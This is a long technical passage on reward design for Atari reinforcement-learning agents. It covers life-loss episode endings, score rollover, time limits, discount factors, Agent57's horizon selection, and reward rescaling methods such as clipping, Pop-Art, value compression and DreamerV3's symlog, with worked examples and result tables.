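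In a study of 11 people choosing between rewards for Hungry Thirsty, participants were 41% more likely to pick a reward that produced a good policy when they had the measure. They also reported a mental workload 1.5 times lower, and 82% preferred having the measure. The sample is very small, and choosing a reward from a set is easier than writing one. In a follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), people wrote their own rewards for Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The measure also helped them, but they still revised their designs 40 times.

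Any such comparison covers only the runs that someone has looked at, and a trained agent may behave in ways that don't appear in any of them. Rewards learned from data have the same weakness. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* proves that a low enough average error in the learned reward guarantees a policy close to the best. But a reward that looks accurate on its data can still produce a very poor policy, mainly because training moves the agent into situations that are rare in the data.

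## Choosing which points count: lost lives, the end of play and discounting

A designer who uses a game's score as the reward still has to decide when an episode ends, how long play may go on, and how much weight to give later points. These decisions change which points enter the return, and so what the agent learns to do, even though the game still awards points for the same things.

### Whether a lost life ends the episode

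Many Atari games give the player several lives. Losing a life usually gives a reward of 0. The emulator outputs the number of lives left, which a designer can use to end the training episode as soon as the agent loses one. DeepMind trained the 2015 version of DQN this way, although its test games ran until every life was gone.

The effect comes from the Q-learning target, r + γ × max Q(s′, a′), whose second term is zero at the end of an episode. Suppose an agent playing Breakout, with γ at 0.99, is about to hit the ball or miss it. It estimates a return of 10 after a hit and 8 from the start of its next life. If the episode ends only when the game does, the target is 9.9 for hitting and 7.9 for missing. If the episode also ends when a life is lost, the target for missing is 0. The gap between the two actions then grows from 2 to 9.9, which makes it easier for an imprecise network to learn.

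Almost all Atari rewards are positive, so a target of zero is about as low as possible. *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017) therefore says the setting in effect trains the agent to avoid losing a life at all costs. The paper compared training with and without the setting in Breakout and Seaquest. In one game, the agent without it caught up about halfway through training, though its scores varied much more. In the other, the agent with it stayed well ahead throughout. *Observe and Look Further* (2018) says the setting makes the agent risk averse.

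The end-of-episode signal gives the agent information that the score does not contain, and this information can be very useful. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) points out that a reward of +1 for every step alive and 0 at death is enough for a high score in Breakout, because a longer game brings more points. The study was of agents that explore without any score, so the researchers removed the signal.

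Machado and colleagues agreed that agents often struggle to learn why lives matter when an episode ends only when the game does. They still recommended that setting, because the count of lives is game-specific information that a general agent should do without, and because the benefit of using it was doubtful.

The doubt came largely from Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player explores a maze of rooms full of traps and collects keys. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) reports that one agent averaged 1,127 points after 200 million frames when lost lives did not end its episodes, and 143 when they did. In both cases the emulator sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random. Without that randomness, the paper reports 273.70 for both settings, an exact match that may be a copying error. Its explanation is that losing a life in most games is very different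 from starting again. In Breakout, for example, bricks stay knocked out after a life is lost. *Dopamine* (2018), which describes a software framework for such experiments, reports better results with the life-loss setting in some simpler games. The framework leaves the setting off by default because an agent trained with it cannot learn the real consequences of losing a life.

Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, followed the recommendation when they retrained Rainbow, a successor to DQN that combines six improvements. They measured results on a scale from random play at 0% to the human world record at 100%. Rainbow's median score fell from the 4.2% its creators had obtained to 2.6%. But they also added random action repeats and made all 18 joystick actions available, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from removing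 the life signal.

Researchers still use both settings. *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (2024) includes results with episodes that end when the agent loses a life, and gives the usual reason that this may help the agent quickly learn the significance of death.

### Agents that sacrificed lives

In Montezuma's Revenge, agents built at Uber AI learned to give up lives to get past hazards or to get back to the entrance of a room more quickly. *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* had earlier defended the life-loss setting partly on the ground that it is hard to imagine the best policy ever losing a life on purpose. In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2021) presented the algorithms behind these agents, a family called Go-Explore, which store the situations an agent has reached, return to a promising one and explore from there. Some versions return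 by restoring a saved state of the emulator, but the agents that gave up lives had to play their way back using a learned policy.

Dying can increase an agent's return. Suppose an item worth 100 points lies 20 steps from the entrance, and the agent is 80 steps from the entrance on the other side. Walking to the item takes 100 steps, so with γ = 0.99 the return is 100 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37. Dying puts the agent back at the entrance immediately, for a return of 100 × 0.99²⁰, or 82. If a lost life ended the episode, dying would have a return of 0 and the agent would walk. The score includes no penalty for a lost life, so an agent with lives to spare has no reason to protect all of them.

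The habit caused trouble because of a fault in the Arcade Learning Environment. Its version of Montezuma's Revenge does not let a player on the last life go on to the next level, although the original game does. The agents frequently reached the treasure room with no lives left and could get no further. For this version of Go-Explore, Ecoffet and colleagues therefore ended episodes at the first death, a change that avoids the fault without making the game easier. The agents then averaged 97,728 points. They had help that the 2016 agent lacked, including their room number, position and keys, so the scores are not comparable. But the result shows that ending episodes at a lost life need not prevent progress in this game.

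### When the score counter rolls over

In some games the score counter has only six digits. If an agent at 999,900 earns 200 points, the counter rolls over to 000,100. The emulator then computes a reward of 100 − 999,900 = −999,800, which is one million less than the correct reward of +200.

The rewards still add up to the counter's final reading, but that reading no longer equals the number of points earned. An agent that earns 2,300,000 points gets a reported score of 300,000, so a weaker agent that dies at 900,000 appears three times as good.

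This happens in Asterix, where the ideal policy under the faulty reward is to stop scoring just before the counter resets, as Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues note in *Return-based Scaling* (2021). When Toromanoff and colleagues first trained Rainbow on the game, its scores climbed to a million and then collapsed to apparently random values between zero and a million. But the agent was playing almost perfectly and passing the limit many times per game. They saw the same pattern in the published Asterix results for Rainbow and Ape-X, another successor to DQN, and found the same fault in Video Pinball and Defender.

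Rainbow could keep playing well because it learned from clipped rewards. Clipping turned the false reward of about −1,000,000 into −1, which hardly matters among many rewards of +1. The fault did little harm to learning but made the reported scores, which use unclipped points, almost meaningless. Agents that learn from unclipped rewards lack this protection. Schaul and colleagues found repeated collapses in Asterix when they used Pop-Art, a method that keeps adjusting the scale of the learning targets to recent experience.

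Nobody had noticed the rollover in Montezuma's Revenge because no earlier agent had scored close to a million. Ecoffet and colleagues patched the emulator, and their best agents then averaged 1,731,645 points, above the human world record of 1.2 million. The unpatched emulator would have reported a score of 1,731,645 as 731,645. Toromanoff and colleagues advise experimenters to watch for extremely large negative rewards and ignore any caused by a rollover.

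### Time limits and stalled games

Experimenters usually stop a game after a fixed time, even if the agent is still playing. Machado and colleagues allowed 5 minutes of play, while most later work allowed 30. Toromanoff and colleagues point out that in easy games such as Atlantis and Enduro a trained agent never dies, so its score grows roughly in proportion to the time allowed. The same agent would score about six times as much under the longer limit. A limit also hides differences between good agents. Rainbow, Ape-X and IQN, all successors to DQN, have almost identical published scores in Atlantis and Video Pinball because all three played until time ran out.

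The Go-Explore agents that averaged 1.7 million points in Montezuma's Revenge were also limited to 400,000 frames, or just under two hours. When Ecoffet and colleagues removed the limit, one agent frequently passed 40 million points after about 58 hours of continuous play.

Toromanoff and colleagues recommend setting practically no limit on how long a game lasts (they used 100 hours) and stopping it only after 5 minutes without any reward. They added the 5-minute rule because some games can stall forever. In Battle Zone, a fault in the emulator could leave the agent stuck, and more than 20 hours of random actions didn't earn a reward or end the game.

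The table gives their results for Rainbow and for Rainbow-IQN, their combination of two existing agents. The medians cover 58 games and are on the scale from random play to the world record.

| Time limit | Rainbow: median | Rainbow: games above the record | Rainbow-IQN: median | Rainbow-IQN: games above the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.35% | 0 | 2.61% | 0 |
| 30 minutes | 2.61% | 1 | 2.81% | 1 |
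| None | 2.83% | 3 | 3.13% | 4 |

The medians barely change because in a typical game both agents scored far below the record, however long they could play. The time limit matters most in the few games where the agent can survive almost indefinitely.

Other games stall until the player presses a button. Breakout needs Fire to start, and some games need a button press after every lost life. An agent that has not learned this can stay stuck on a motionless screen for a long time, filling its stored experience with useless frames. Toromanoff and colleagues think the problem gets worse when a lost life doesn't end the episode, and when the agent must choose among all 18 actions, including those that do nothing in the game. They think a general agent should be able to learn to press the button, so they do not count the stalling as a fault in the emulator.

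But the reward gives the agent little reason to hurry. With γ at 0.99, if pressing Fire now has a return of 10, waiting one step and then pressing it has a return of 9.9. Without discounting or a time limit, waiting would not lower the return at all, as with the maze robot that never learned to hurry.

### How far ahead a discount factor reaches

To turn a discount factor into a length of time, add up the weights it gives to all future rewards:

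S = 1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + …

Multiplying the sum of the weights, S = 1 + γ + γ² + …, by γ removes its first term, so γS = S − 1, which gives S = 1/(1 − γ). This is the same total weight as counting the next 1/(1 − γ) rewards in full and ignoring all later ones. Researchers call this number of steps the effective horizon. The weights shrink gradually, so a reward at the horizon still counts for about 37% of its value.

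An Atari agent that acts once every four frames makes 15 decisions a second. The table converts the horizon to seconds and shows how much a point counts after a delay of 30 seconds (450 decisions) or a minute (900 decisions).

| γ | Effective horizon | In seconds | Weight after 30 seconds | Weight after 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 7 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.997 | 333 steps | 22 | 26% | 7% |
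| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 67 | 64% | 41% |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 steps | 667 | 96% | 91% |

The first row helps explain why agents struggle to learn that lives matter. Suppose an agent has three lives that last about 30 seconds each. If it loses one now, the game will end after about 60 seconds instead of 90. The points it gives up are all at least a minute away, so with γ at 0.99 they count for almost nothing. Ending the episode when a life is lost makes the loss immediate.

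Discounting can also change which of two plans is best. Suppose an agent can take only one of two routes, one leading to 100 points after 5 seconds and the other to 300 points after 20 seconds.

| Route | No discounting | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 points after 75 steps | 100 | 47 | 93 |
| 300 points after 300 steps | 300 | 15 | 222 |

With γ at 0.99, an agent that maximises its discounted return takes the route that scores 200 points less. More training would not correct this choice, because the agent already maximises the return it was given. The two routes have equal discounted returns when 100γ⁷⁵ = 300γ³⁰⁰, which means γ²²⁵ = 1/3 and γ is about 0.995. Above that value, the longer route has the higher discounted return.

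A γ closer to 1 gives distant rewards more weight but makes learning harder. Q-learning builds each estimate from the next one, so an error in a distant estimate passes back to earlier ones, shrinking by a factor of γ at every step. After 450 steps, 1% of the error is left with γ at 0.99 and 96% with γ at 0.9999. A higher γ also lets more chance events affect the return, so the agent needs more experience to tell good luck from a good action. *Observe and Look Further* raised γ to 0.999 only with an extra term in its training objective.

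### Skiing

In Skiing, an extreme case, the player skis downhill through a series of gates as fast as possible, and each missed gate adds five seconds to the final time. According to *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm* (2021), the agent receives a negative reward at every step for elapsed time, but the penalty for missed gates comes only at the end. Clipping makes the game impossible to learn, because the final penalty then counts no more than the penalty for a single step.

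In a simplified version, each step gives a reward of −1, so a five-second penalty is worth −75. Suppose the agent can finish in 500 steps by skipping the first gate, or in 510 by going through it. Without discounting, the return is −575 for skipping and −510 for going through. With γ at 0.99, the penalty shrinks to −0.49 because it arrives after 500 steps, and the ten extra steps, which also come at the end, shrink to −0.06. Going through the gate is still better, but only by 0.43 in a return of about −100. An error of 1% in the network's estimates would hide that difference. With γ at 0.998, the difference is 24 in a return of about −320, which is far easier to detect. *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm* gives about this value, 1 − 1/500, as the minimum for effective learning.

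Discounting can also make it best never to finish. Suppose an agent has missed two gates and is about to cross the line, where it faces a penalty of 150. If it waits one step, it loses 1 for the step and the penalty then counts as 0.99 × 150 = 148.5, for a total loss of 149.5. Waiting is slightly better, and it will be again at the next step. If the skier can stand still, the best policy is to wait forever, for a total discounted loss of 100. In general, waiting is better whenever the penalty is larger than the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.998, the agent would have to miss seven gates before waiting became better.

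Because the rewards are steadily negative, a new network's predictions also tend to start far too high. They are usually near zero, but in the simplified game with γ at 0.99 the correct values near the start are around −100. Schaul and colleagues found that their agent could take 500 million frames of Skiing just to get its average prediction right. When they set the network's initial output to the average return in early play, the agent reached human level in under 2 billion frames. They describe this experiment, with three runs per setting, as preliminary.

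Some researchers replace the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) calls the standard reward malformed and sparse. Its agents trained on a reward based on the skier's orientation and speed, plus a bonus of 100,000 whenever the score changed. The reported results still use the original score.

### Agent57 and the choice of a discount factor

Skiing needs a long horizon, but a long horizon can make learning unstable in other games. In *Agent57*, Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) tested this with R2D2, an earlier DeepMind agent. With γ fixed at 0.9999, R2D2 beat the standard human benchmark in Skiing. Across the full set of games, the same setting made it very unstable and lowered its final performance.

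Agent57 learns 32 policies at once in a shared network. Each policy has its own discount factor, from 0.99 to 0.9999, and its own weight on a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. At the start of each episode, a controller picks one policy to play, mostly favouring those that have recently scored best while still trying the others.

The controller compares policies by their undiscounted score in the real game, because returns calculated with different discount factors aren't comparable. In the simplified Skiing run, 500 steps add up to a discounted penalty of 99 with γ at 0.99 and 488 with γ at 0.9999, so the lowest discount factor would look best however badly its policy skied. Comparing undiscounted scores lets the system adjust the discount factor to get more points.

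The controller quickly settled on a high discount factor in Skiing, but in Hero it generally kept a low one throughout. In Gravitar, Crazy Climber, Beam Rider and James Bond, it started with low discount factors and moved to higher ones as the agent improved. To measure the effect of choosing the discount factor on its own, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues added the controller to R2D2 without the exploration bonus. With the controller, R2D2 beat the human benchmark in 54 of 57 games, compared with 52 without it.

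Agent57 was the first learning agent to beat the human benchmark in all 57 Atari games. It passed the benchmark in 51 games within 5 billion frames, but the last game, Skiing, took 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of play at normal speed. Its final Skiing score was about −4,200, compared with −4,337 for the human benchmark, −17,098 for random play and −3,272 for a perfect run. Go-Explore reached −3,660 in a harder version of the test that repeated some actions at random.

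Agent57 does much of its computation because it does not know in advance which horizon a game needs. The agent in *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm* beat Agent57's score on Skiing with less than a thousandth of the computation. The researchers call the comparison unfair because they had tuned their settings so that the discount factor suited Skiing.

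## Rescaling rewards: clipping, normalising and compressing

Rewards vary widely in size between games. A point in Pong is worth 1, while the last ghost in a Ms. Pac-Man chase is worth 1,600. A neural network takes larger learning steps when rewards are larger, so settings that work in one game can fail in another. Designers therefore rescale the rewards, or the values that the network learns from them. Reward clipping, the most common method, can change which policy is best, though some other methods do not.

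### Why the size of a reward matters

The highest possible scores in Atari games range from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball, according to *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (Sullivan, Huang and colleagues, 2023).

A network with two weights, v and w, can show the problem. Its prediction is v × w, and training changes each weight by the step size times the error times the other weight. Suppose both weights start at 1, the step size is 0.1 and the target is 2. The error is 1, so both weights rise to 1.1 and the prediction improves from 1 to 1.21. If the rewards are 100 times larger, the target is 200 and the error is 199. Both weights jump to 20.9, and the prediction overshoots to 437, then to about 225,000 on the next step. A step size of 0.001 would let the prediction settle at 200, but learning in the game with the smaller rewards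 would start a hundred times more slowly.

The problem arises in networks with more than one layer. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) points out that updates to the lower layers depend on both the error and the weights above them. Both grow with the targets, so doubling the targets makes these updates four times as large.

The size of the targets also depends on how often rewards arrive and on the discount factor, and it changes as the agent improves. Schaul and colleagues found that the loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce, could differ between Atari games by ten orders of magnitude. Common optimisers such as Adam partly solve this problem by dividing each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, which give the direction and size of the correction needed to reduce the error.

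### Which changes leave the best policy alone

Multiplying every reward by the same positive constant c multiplies every return by c:

cr₁ + γcr₂ + γ²cr₃ + … = c × (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change how policies rank by expected return. A designer can therefore divide all the rewards in a game by 100 without changing which policy is best.

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best behaviour unchanged only if the reward is all that the agent maximises. Many algorithms add a bonus for keeping actions varied, and developers of language models usually subtract a penalty for drifting from the original model. Suppose a change in behaviour raises a model's reward by 1 and its penalty by 2. The change lowers the total by 1, but if the developers multiply all rewards by 10 and leave the penalty as it was, the same change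 raises the total by 8.

Adding a constant to every reward is riskier, because the constant is added more times in a longer episode. Suppose one policy finishes a game in 100 steps with 10 points, and another takes 200 steps and gets 8. Without discounting, the first is better. If the designer adds 0.1 to every reward, the totals become 20 and 28, and the slower policy ranks higher. The ranking doesn't change if all episodes have the same length, or if they never end, since the constant then adds the same amount to every return. Schaul and colleagues also note that with a constant added, the network has to learn how long the episode will last.

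This rules out the standard statistical trick of subtracting the average from a set of numbers and dividing by their spread. Dividing rewards by their spread is harmless, but subtracting their average may not be.

Clipping changes large rewards more than small ones. In the 2013 version of DQN, Mnih and colleagues set every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1 during training, and left zeros alone. This limited the size of the errors and let them use the same step size for all seven games. Because Atari scores are whole numbers, limiting rewards to the range from −1 to 1 has the same effect. The undiscounted return becomes the number of times the agent gains points minus the number of times it loses them.

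If every scoring event in a game is worth the same, clipping divides the rewards by a constant. It has no effect in Pong, where all rewards are −1, 0 or 1. In other games it can change the best policy. *Observe and Look Further* gives the example of a simplified bowling game with one throw. The real reward is the number of pins knocked down, but with clipping, any policy that always knocks down at least one pin is optimal.

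Clipping can also hide rare disasters. A move that gains 1 point nine times out of ten and loses 100 points the tenth time has a clipped total of +8 over ten tries and a real total of −91.

### Pellets and ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man

In Ms. Pac-Man, the player eats pellets in a maze while four ghosts give chase. Eating a power pill makes the ghosts edible for a short time. In the Atari version, a pellet is worth 10 points, a power pill 50, and the four ghosts eaten after one power pill 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 in turn. *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) and Arcade History's *Ms. Pac-Man [Model CX2675]* both list these values. Van Hasselt and colleagues give a pellet as 25 points, which seems to be a mistake but would not affect the comparison below.

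| Option | Points | Clipped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve pellets | 12 × 10 = 120 | 12 |
| One power pill and four ghosts | 50 + 200 + 400 + 800 + 1,600 = 3,050 | 5 |

If an agent has time for only one of these, the ghosts are worth about 25 times as many points, but with clipped rewards the pellets are worth more than twice as much as the ghosts. The ghost hunt scores as many points as 305 pellets, yet an agent trained on clipped rewards should give it up for six. Clipping also reduces the reward for a bonus fruit such as the banana from 5,000 to 1.

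*JAXtari* (2026), a remake of the Atari test suite with games that users can modify, includes a version of Ms. Pac-Man that removes the points for pellets and multiplies the reward for eating ghosts. Clipping would cancel the multiplication, because each ghost would still count as 1. But with no points for pellets, an agent trained on clipped rewards would still have a reason to hunt ghosts.

### Pop-Art: normalising what the network predicts

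Van Hasselt and colleagues proposed leaving the rewards alone and normalising the network's learning targets. Their method, Pop-Art, keeps a running average μ of the Q-learning targets, written Y, and a running average ν of their squares:

μ_new = (1 − β) × μ + β × Y

ν_new = (1 − β) × ν + β × Y²

σ_new² = ν_new − μ_new²

The number β sets how quickly the averages follow new data. The network learns to predict (Y − μ)/σ, where Y is the target and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the targets. This value usually stays close to zero. To convert a prediction back to points, the algorithm multiplies the network's output by σ and adds μ.

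Subtracting μ is safe here, although subtracting a constant from the rewards can be harmful. Pop-Art adds μ back before it uses a prediction to compute the next target, so the values still describe the original rewards.

But changing μ and σ would alter every prediction at once, including the accurate ones. Suppose μ is 10, σ is 5 and the network outputs 2 for some screen, so the predicted value is 5 × 2 + 10 = 20. If a run of high scores then moves μ to 30 and σ to 20, the same output would mean 20 × 2 + 30 = 70, although nothing suggests that the old prediction was wrong.

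Pop-Art prevents this by adjusting the last layer of the network whenever μ and σ change. If w stands for the layer's weights and b for the constant it adds, the new values are

w_new = w × σ/σ_new

b_new = (σ × b + μ − μ_new)/σ_new

In the example, suppose the output of 2 came from a signal of 1.5 with w = 1 and b = 0.5. The new weight is 0.25 and the new constant is (2.5 + 10 − 30)/20 = −0.875. The output becomes 0.25 × 1.5 − 0.875 = −0.5, and 20 × (−0.5) + 30 is still 20. The method's name is short for "Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets", which describes its two parts.

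The algorithm updates μ and σ before the network learns from a new target, so a sudden huge reward raises σ first, which limits the learning step it can cause. Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that a normalised target is always within √((1 − β)/β) of zero. With β at 0.0001, that limit is about 100, however large the rewards are.

They first tested this on a small task that wasn't a game. A network had to convert binary numbers between 0 and 1,023 into decimal, but every thousandth example was 65,535. Without normalisation, the network had to learn in very small steps to keep the large examples from disrupting it, so it hardly improved on the rest. With normalisation but without the adjustment to the last layer, it learned faster, but each large example made its predictions for the small ones worse. With both normalisation and the adjustment, it did much better.

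### What changed in 57 games

Van Hasselt and colleagues then trained Double DQN, a version of DQN that reduces its tendency to overestimate values, on 57 Atari games. They compared training on clipped rewards, on unclipped rewards, and on unclipped rewards using Pop-Art.

With unclipped rewards, the games' median gradient sizes during training spanned more than six orders of magnitude across the middle 95% of games, so no single step size could suit them all. Clipping reduced this range to almost four orders of magnitude, and Pop-Art reduced it to less than two, with medians between about 1 and 20. Clipping leaves a wide range because it evens out the size of rewards but not how often they arrive.

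Pop-Art and clipping scored similarly overall. Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping in 32 of the 57 games. On a scale where random play is 0% and a human player is 100%, the median difference was +0.4% and the mean difference was +34%. Individual games showed large differences in both directions.

| Game | Random play | Human | Clipped rewards | Pop-Art |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 6,952 | 2,711 | 4,964 |
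| Centipede | 2,091 | 12,017 | 5,409 | 49,066 |
| Bowling | 23 | 161 | 68 | 102 |
| Time Pilot | 3,568 | 5,229 | 8,339 | 4,870 |
| Star Gunner | 664 | 10,250 | 60,142 | 589 |
| Skiing | −17,098 | −4,337 | −9,022 | −13,585 |

The Ms. Pac-Man result fits the arithmetic above. The agent trained with Pop-Art learned to hunt ghosts, and its score rose by 83%.

In Time Pilot, a game of aerial combat, however, the clipped agent scored more over a whole game than the Pop-Art agent. The Pop-Art agent learned to shoot the mothership quickly, which earns many points and leads to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything else that moved, which was the safer strategy.

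Van Hasselt and colleagues blame this partly on the discount factor of 0.99, which gives almost no weight to points more than a dozen or so seconds away. This gives the agent good reason to take a large prize now, even if the next level is more dangerous. Clipping shrank the prize, which happened to offset the error from discounting. Correcting one distortion in a training reward can therefore lower the score if another remains.

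In Skiing, too, learning from the full penalty for missed gates made the agent's score worse. The agent still discounted that late penalty to almost nothing.

Pop-Art can become unstable when the scale of the targets changes suddenly, as it did in Asterix when the score counter rolled over. *Observe and Look Further* also tested Pop-Art in its agent and found that it did significantly worse than the paper's own method. The paper suggests that μ and σ had no time to adapt because the agent, which also learned from recordings of an expert player, met highly rewarded situations from the start.

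### Compressing large values

Their own method compresses large values instead of normalising them. The network learns h(Q) in place of the action value Q, where

h(z) = sign(z) × (√(|z| + 1) − 1) + εz

Here sign(z) is 1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones, and ε is 0.01. Apart from the last term, the function is close to a square root. It turns 10 points into 2.4, 120 into 11.2 and 3,050 into 84.7, which reduces the ratio between the largest and smallest of these values from 305 to 35.

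Compressed values cannot simply be added together. The algorithm therefore converts its estimate for the next situation back into points, discounts it, adds the reward, and compresses the sum:

target = h(r + γ × h⁻¹(next estimate))

The function h⁻¹ reverses h. If nothing in the game is random, this procedure preserves the best policy. Suppose the network outputs h(Q), where Q stands for the correct action values. Applying h⁻¹ gives Q, discounting and adding the reward gives the correct value for the current action, and compressing that gives h(Q) again, so the update leaves the correct compressed values unchanged. Because h always rises with its input, the action with the highest compressed value also has the highest real value.

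This argument fails when outcomes are random, because the network learns the average of the compressed targets, which is lower than the compressed average. Suppose a risky move has a 5% chance of earning 3,050 points and otherwise earns nothing. Its average value is 152.5 points. The 3,050 points compress to 84.7, so the network learns 0.05 × 84.7 = 4.2, which converts back to only 24 points. With a smaller ε of 0.001, the result is about 14 points.

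An agent using these values would choose twelve pellets for certain, worth 120 points, over the ghost hunt. In real points, the hunt is better whenever its chance of success is above 3.9%, but with compression at ε = 0.01, the agent prefers it only when that chance is above 13.2%. This makes the agent too cautious about gains. It also becomes too careless about losses, treating a 5% chance of losing 3,050 points as a loss of only 24 points.

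Van Hasselt, Quan and colleagues (2019), in *General non-linear Bellman equations*, describe the same effect for a family of such functions. They compare a certain value of 1 with a chance p of getting 2/p, which is worth 2 on average. Ordinary discounting, which multiplies a value v by γ, always favours the gamble. One of their functions replaces γv with (v + 1)^γ − 1. With γ at 0.5 and p at 1%, the certain option is then worth 0.41 and the gamble 0.13.

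The guarantees for games with chance are also weak. *Observe and Look Further* proves that learning settles on a single answer if γ is less than 1 divided by the product of the maximum slopes of h and h⁻¹. For ε = 0.01 these slopes are 0.51 and 100, so the proof covers values of γ below about 0.02, but the agent used 0.999. The paper leaves this gap to future work.

With this method, the agent learned from unclipped rewards and beat an average human player in 40 of 42 games. In six games tested without the compression, learning stayed stable but the scores were significantly worse. In Bowling, the agent scored 211, against 30 for Rainbow, which learned from clipped rewards, and 161 for an average person. But the agent had also seen an expert play, so the comparison with Rainbow does not isolate the effect of leaving rewards unclipped.

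### Why clipping is hard to beat

If clipping changes the task, an agent that learns from the real rewards, rescaled to a manageable size, might score higher. Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using an actor-critic agent, in which an actor chooses actions and a critic estimates future reward. They replaced several settings that researchers had tuned for Atari with methods that adapt automatically, and measured how each replacement affected performance.

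In a chain of nine positions, the basic agent did well only when rewards were near their original size. With Pop-Art, it also handled rewards many times larger or smaller.

Learning from raw rewards went very badly across the 57 Atari games, even though the optimiser adjusted its step sizes and capped the gradients. Pop-Art greatly improved the results, but clipping did significantly better overall. Pop-Art was much better than clipping in some games, including Centipede, where the clipped agent got stuck in a poor strategy.

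Hessel and colleagues conclude that clipping does more than control the scale of rewards. Counting scoring events is a good guide to progress in many Atari games, and it may also make learning easier, possibly because frequent small successes give an agent more to learn from than rare large ones. Schaul and colleagues make a similar point about how Atari games award points. Designers can't rely on event counts outside Atari, because they would be a poor guide in a task where most of the value lies in a few large rewards.

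The experiment on discounting also found that agents scored higher when trained on a reward that differed from the real score. An agent trained on undiscounted rewards, that is, on the real score, performed very poorly overall, although it beat Rainbow and Ape-X at Bowling. A fixed discount factor worked much better, and one that the agent adjusted during training worked slightly better still.

Hessel and colleagues then applied two agents to 28 simulated control tasks without retuning them. The agent with all the adaptive methods did much better than the one with all the Atari settings. This supports adaptive methods in general, but it is weak evidence against clipping, because rewards in these tasks lie between 0 and 1 and clipping would leave them unchanged. The agents also differed in their discounting, in how often they chose actions and in how they processed observations.

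### Learning from clipped and unclipped rewards together

An agent can also learn from both kinds of reward and use whichever gives better play. Schaul and colleagues built one that does this, along with a simpler way of controlling scale called return-based scaling. It divides each learning error by a number σ, where

σ² = Var(R) + Var(γ) × E(G²)

The first term is the variance of the rewards, which measures how much they differ from step to step. In the second term, E(G²) is the average squared return. Designers normally fix the discount factor γ, but the formula treats it as 0 on the last step of an episode, so its variance is larger when episodes are short.

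Suppose a game lasts 100 steps and gives a single reward of 1 at the end, with γ at 0.99 until it drops to 0 on the last step. The variance of the rewards is 0.0099, the variance of γ is 0.0097 and the average squared return is 0.435, which makes σ about 0.12. If the final reward is 100 instead, σ is about 12. Dividing by σ turns an error of 0.1 in the first game and an error of 10 in the second into 0.84, so the network makes updates of the same size in both.

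Unlike Pop-Art, the method uses statistics from everything the agent has seen, so σ adjusts only gradually to a sudden change. It also rescales only the learning errors, leaving the value estimates in the original, unscaled points.

Return-based scaling made no meaningful difference across the 57 games when the agent had a single set of value estimates. Schaul and colleagues think the Adam optimiser already handled the scale well enough. Reward clipping gave a clearly higher mean score than the other scaling methods they tried.

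The result was different for an agent that learned ten sets of estimates in a shared network. Five used clipped rewards and five used unclipped ones, each with a different discount factor from 0 to 1. Without scaling, the sets with large errors dominated training, and the agent did no better than one with a single set. It did much better when scaling was added. At the start of each episode, a controller chose the set most likely to give a high score in real, undiscounted points.

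This arrangement removes the need to decide in advance whether clipping suits a game. The agent may play for clipped rewards in Time Pilot and for real points in Ms. Pac-Man, but the score is always the final measure. Schaul and colleagues attribute a good part of the improvement to the clipped rewards. They ran each game only once, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single game's result.

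### DreamerV3 and the problem of tiny rewards

Rescaling can also fail when rewards are very small or rare. If an agent has found almost no reward, its returns differ only by random errors in its estimates. Dividing the returns by their near-zero spread then turns these errors into large signals.

DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment and practises in it, avoids this by never scaling the actor's learning signal up. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) measure the range S between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent returns, which ignores the most extreme ones. They then divide the signal by S or by 1, whichever is larger. Returns with a range of 500 shrink to a range of 1, but returns with a range of 0.01 stay as they are. Dividing by 0.01 would amplify the noise a hundredfold, which could overwhelm the bonus for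 trying varied actions just when the agent most needs to explore.

DreamerV3 also compresses numbers, with a function called symlog:

symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1)

Symlog barely changes small numbers but shrinks large ones far more than a square root does, turning 3,050 into 8.0. The average symlog of the gamble above is 0.05 × 8.0 = 0.4, so a network that learned this average would value the gamble at about half a point after converting back.

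Hafner and colleagues avoid this problem by having the critic predict, for each situation, the probability of each return on a fixed list. The list runs from about -485 million to 485 million, with wider gaps further from zero. A return that falls between two entries counts partly towards both. If the nearest entries were 2,000 and 4,000, a return of 3,050 would count 47.5% towards the first and 52.5% towards the second, which averages to 3,050. The critic's estimate is the average of the whole list, weighted by probability and measured in ordinary points. The size of a learning step depends on the probabilities and not on the returns, so large returns don't cause large steps.

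The table compares how each method values the two options, assuming the network has learned perfectly. The clipping row is in clipped rewards and the others are in points.

| Method | Twelve pellets for certain | 5% chance of 3,050 points |
|---|---|---|
| No rescaling | 120 | 152.5 |
| Clipping | 12 | 0.25 |
| Pop-Art | 120 | 152.5 |
| Square-root compression, ε = 0.01 | 120 | 24 |
| Average of symlog values | 120 | 0.5 |
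| DreamerV3's list of returns | 120 | 152.5 |

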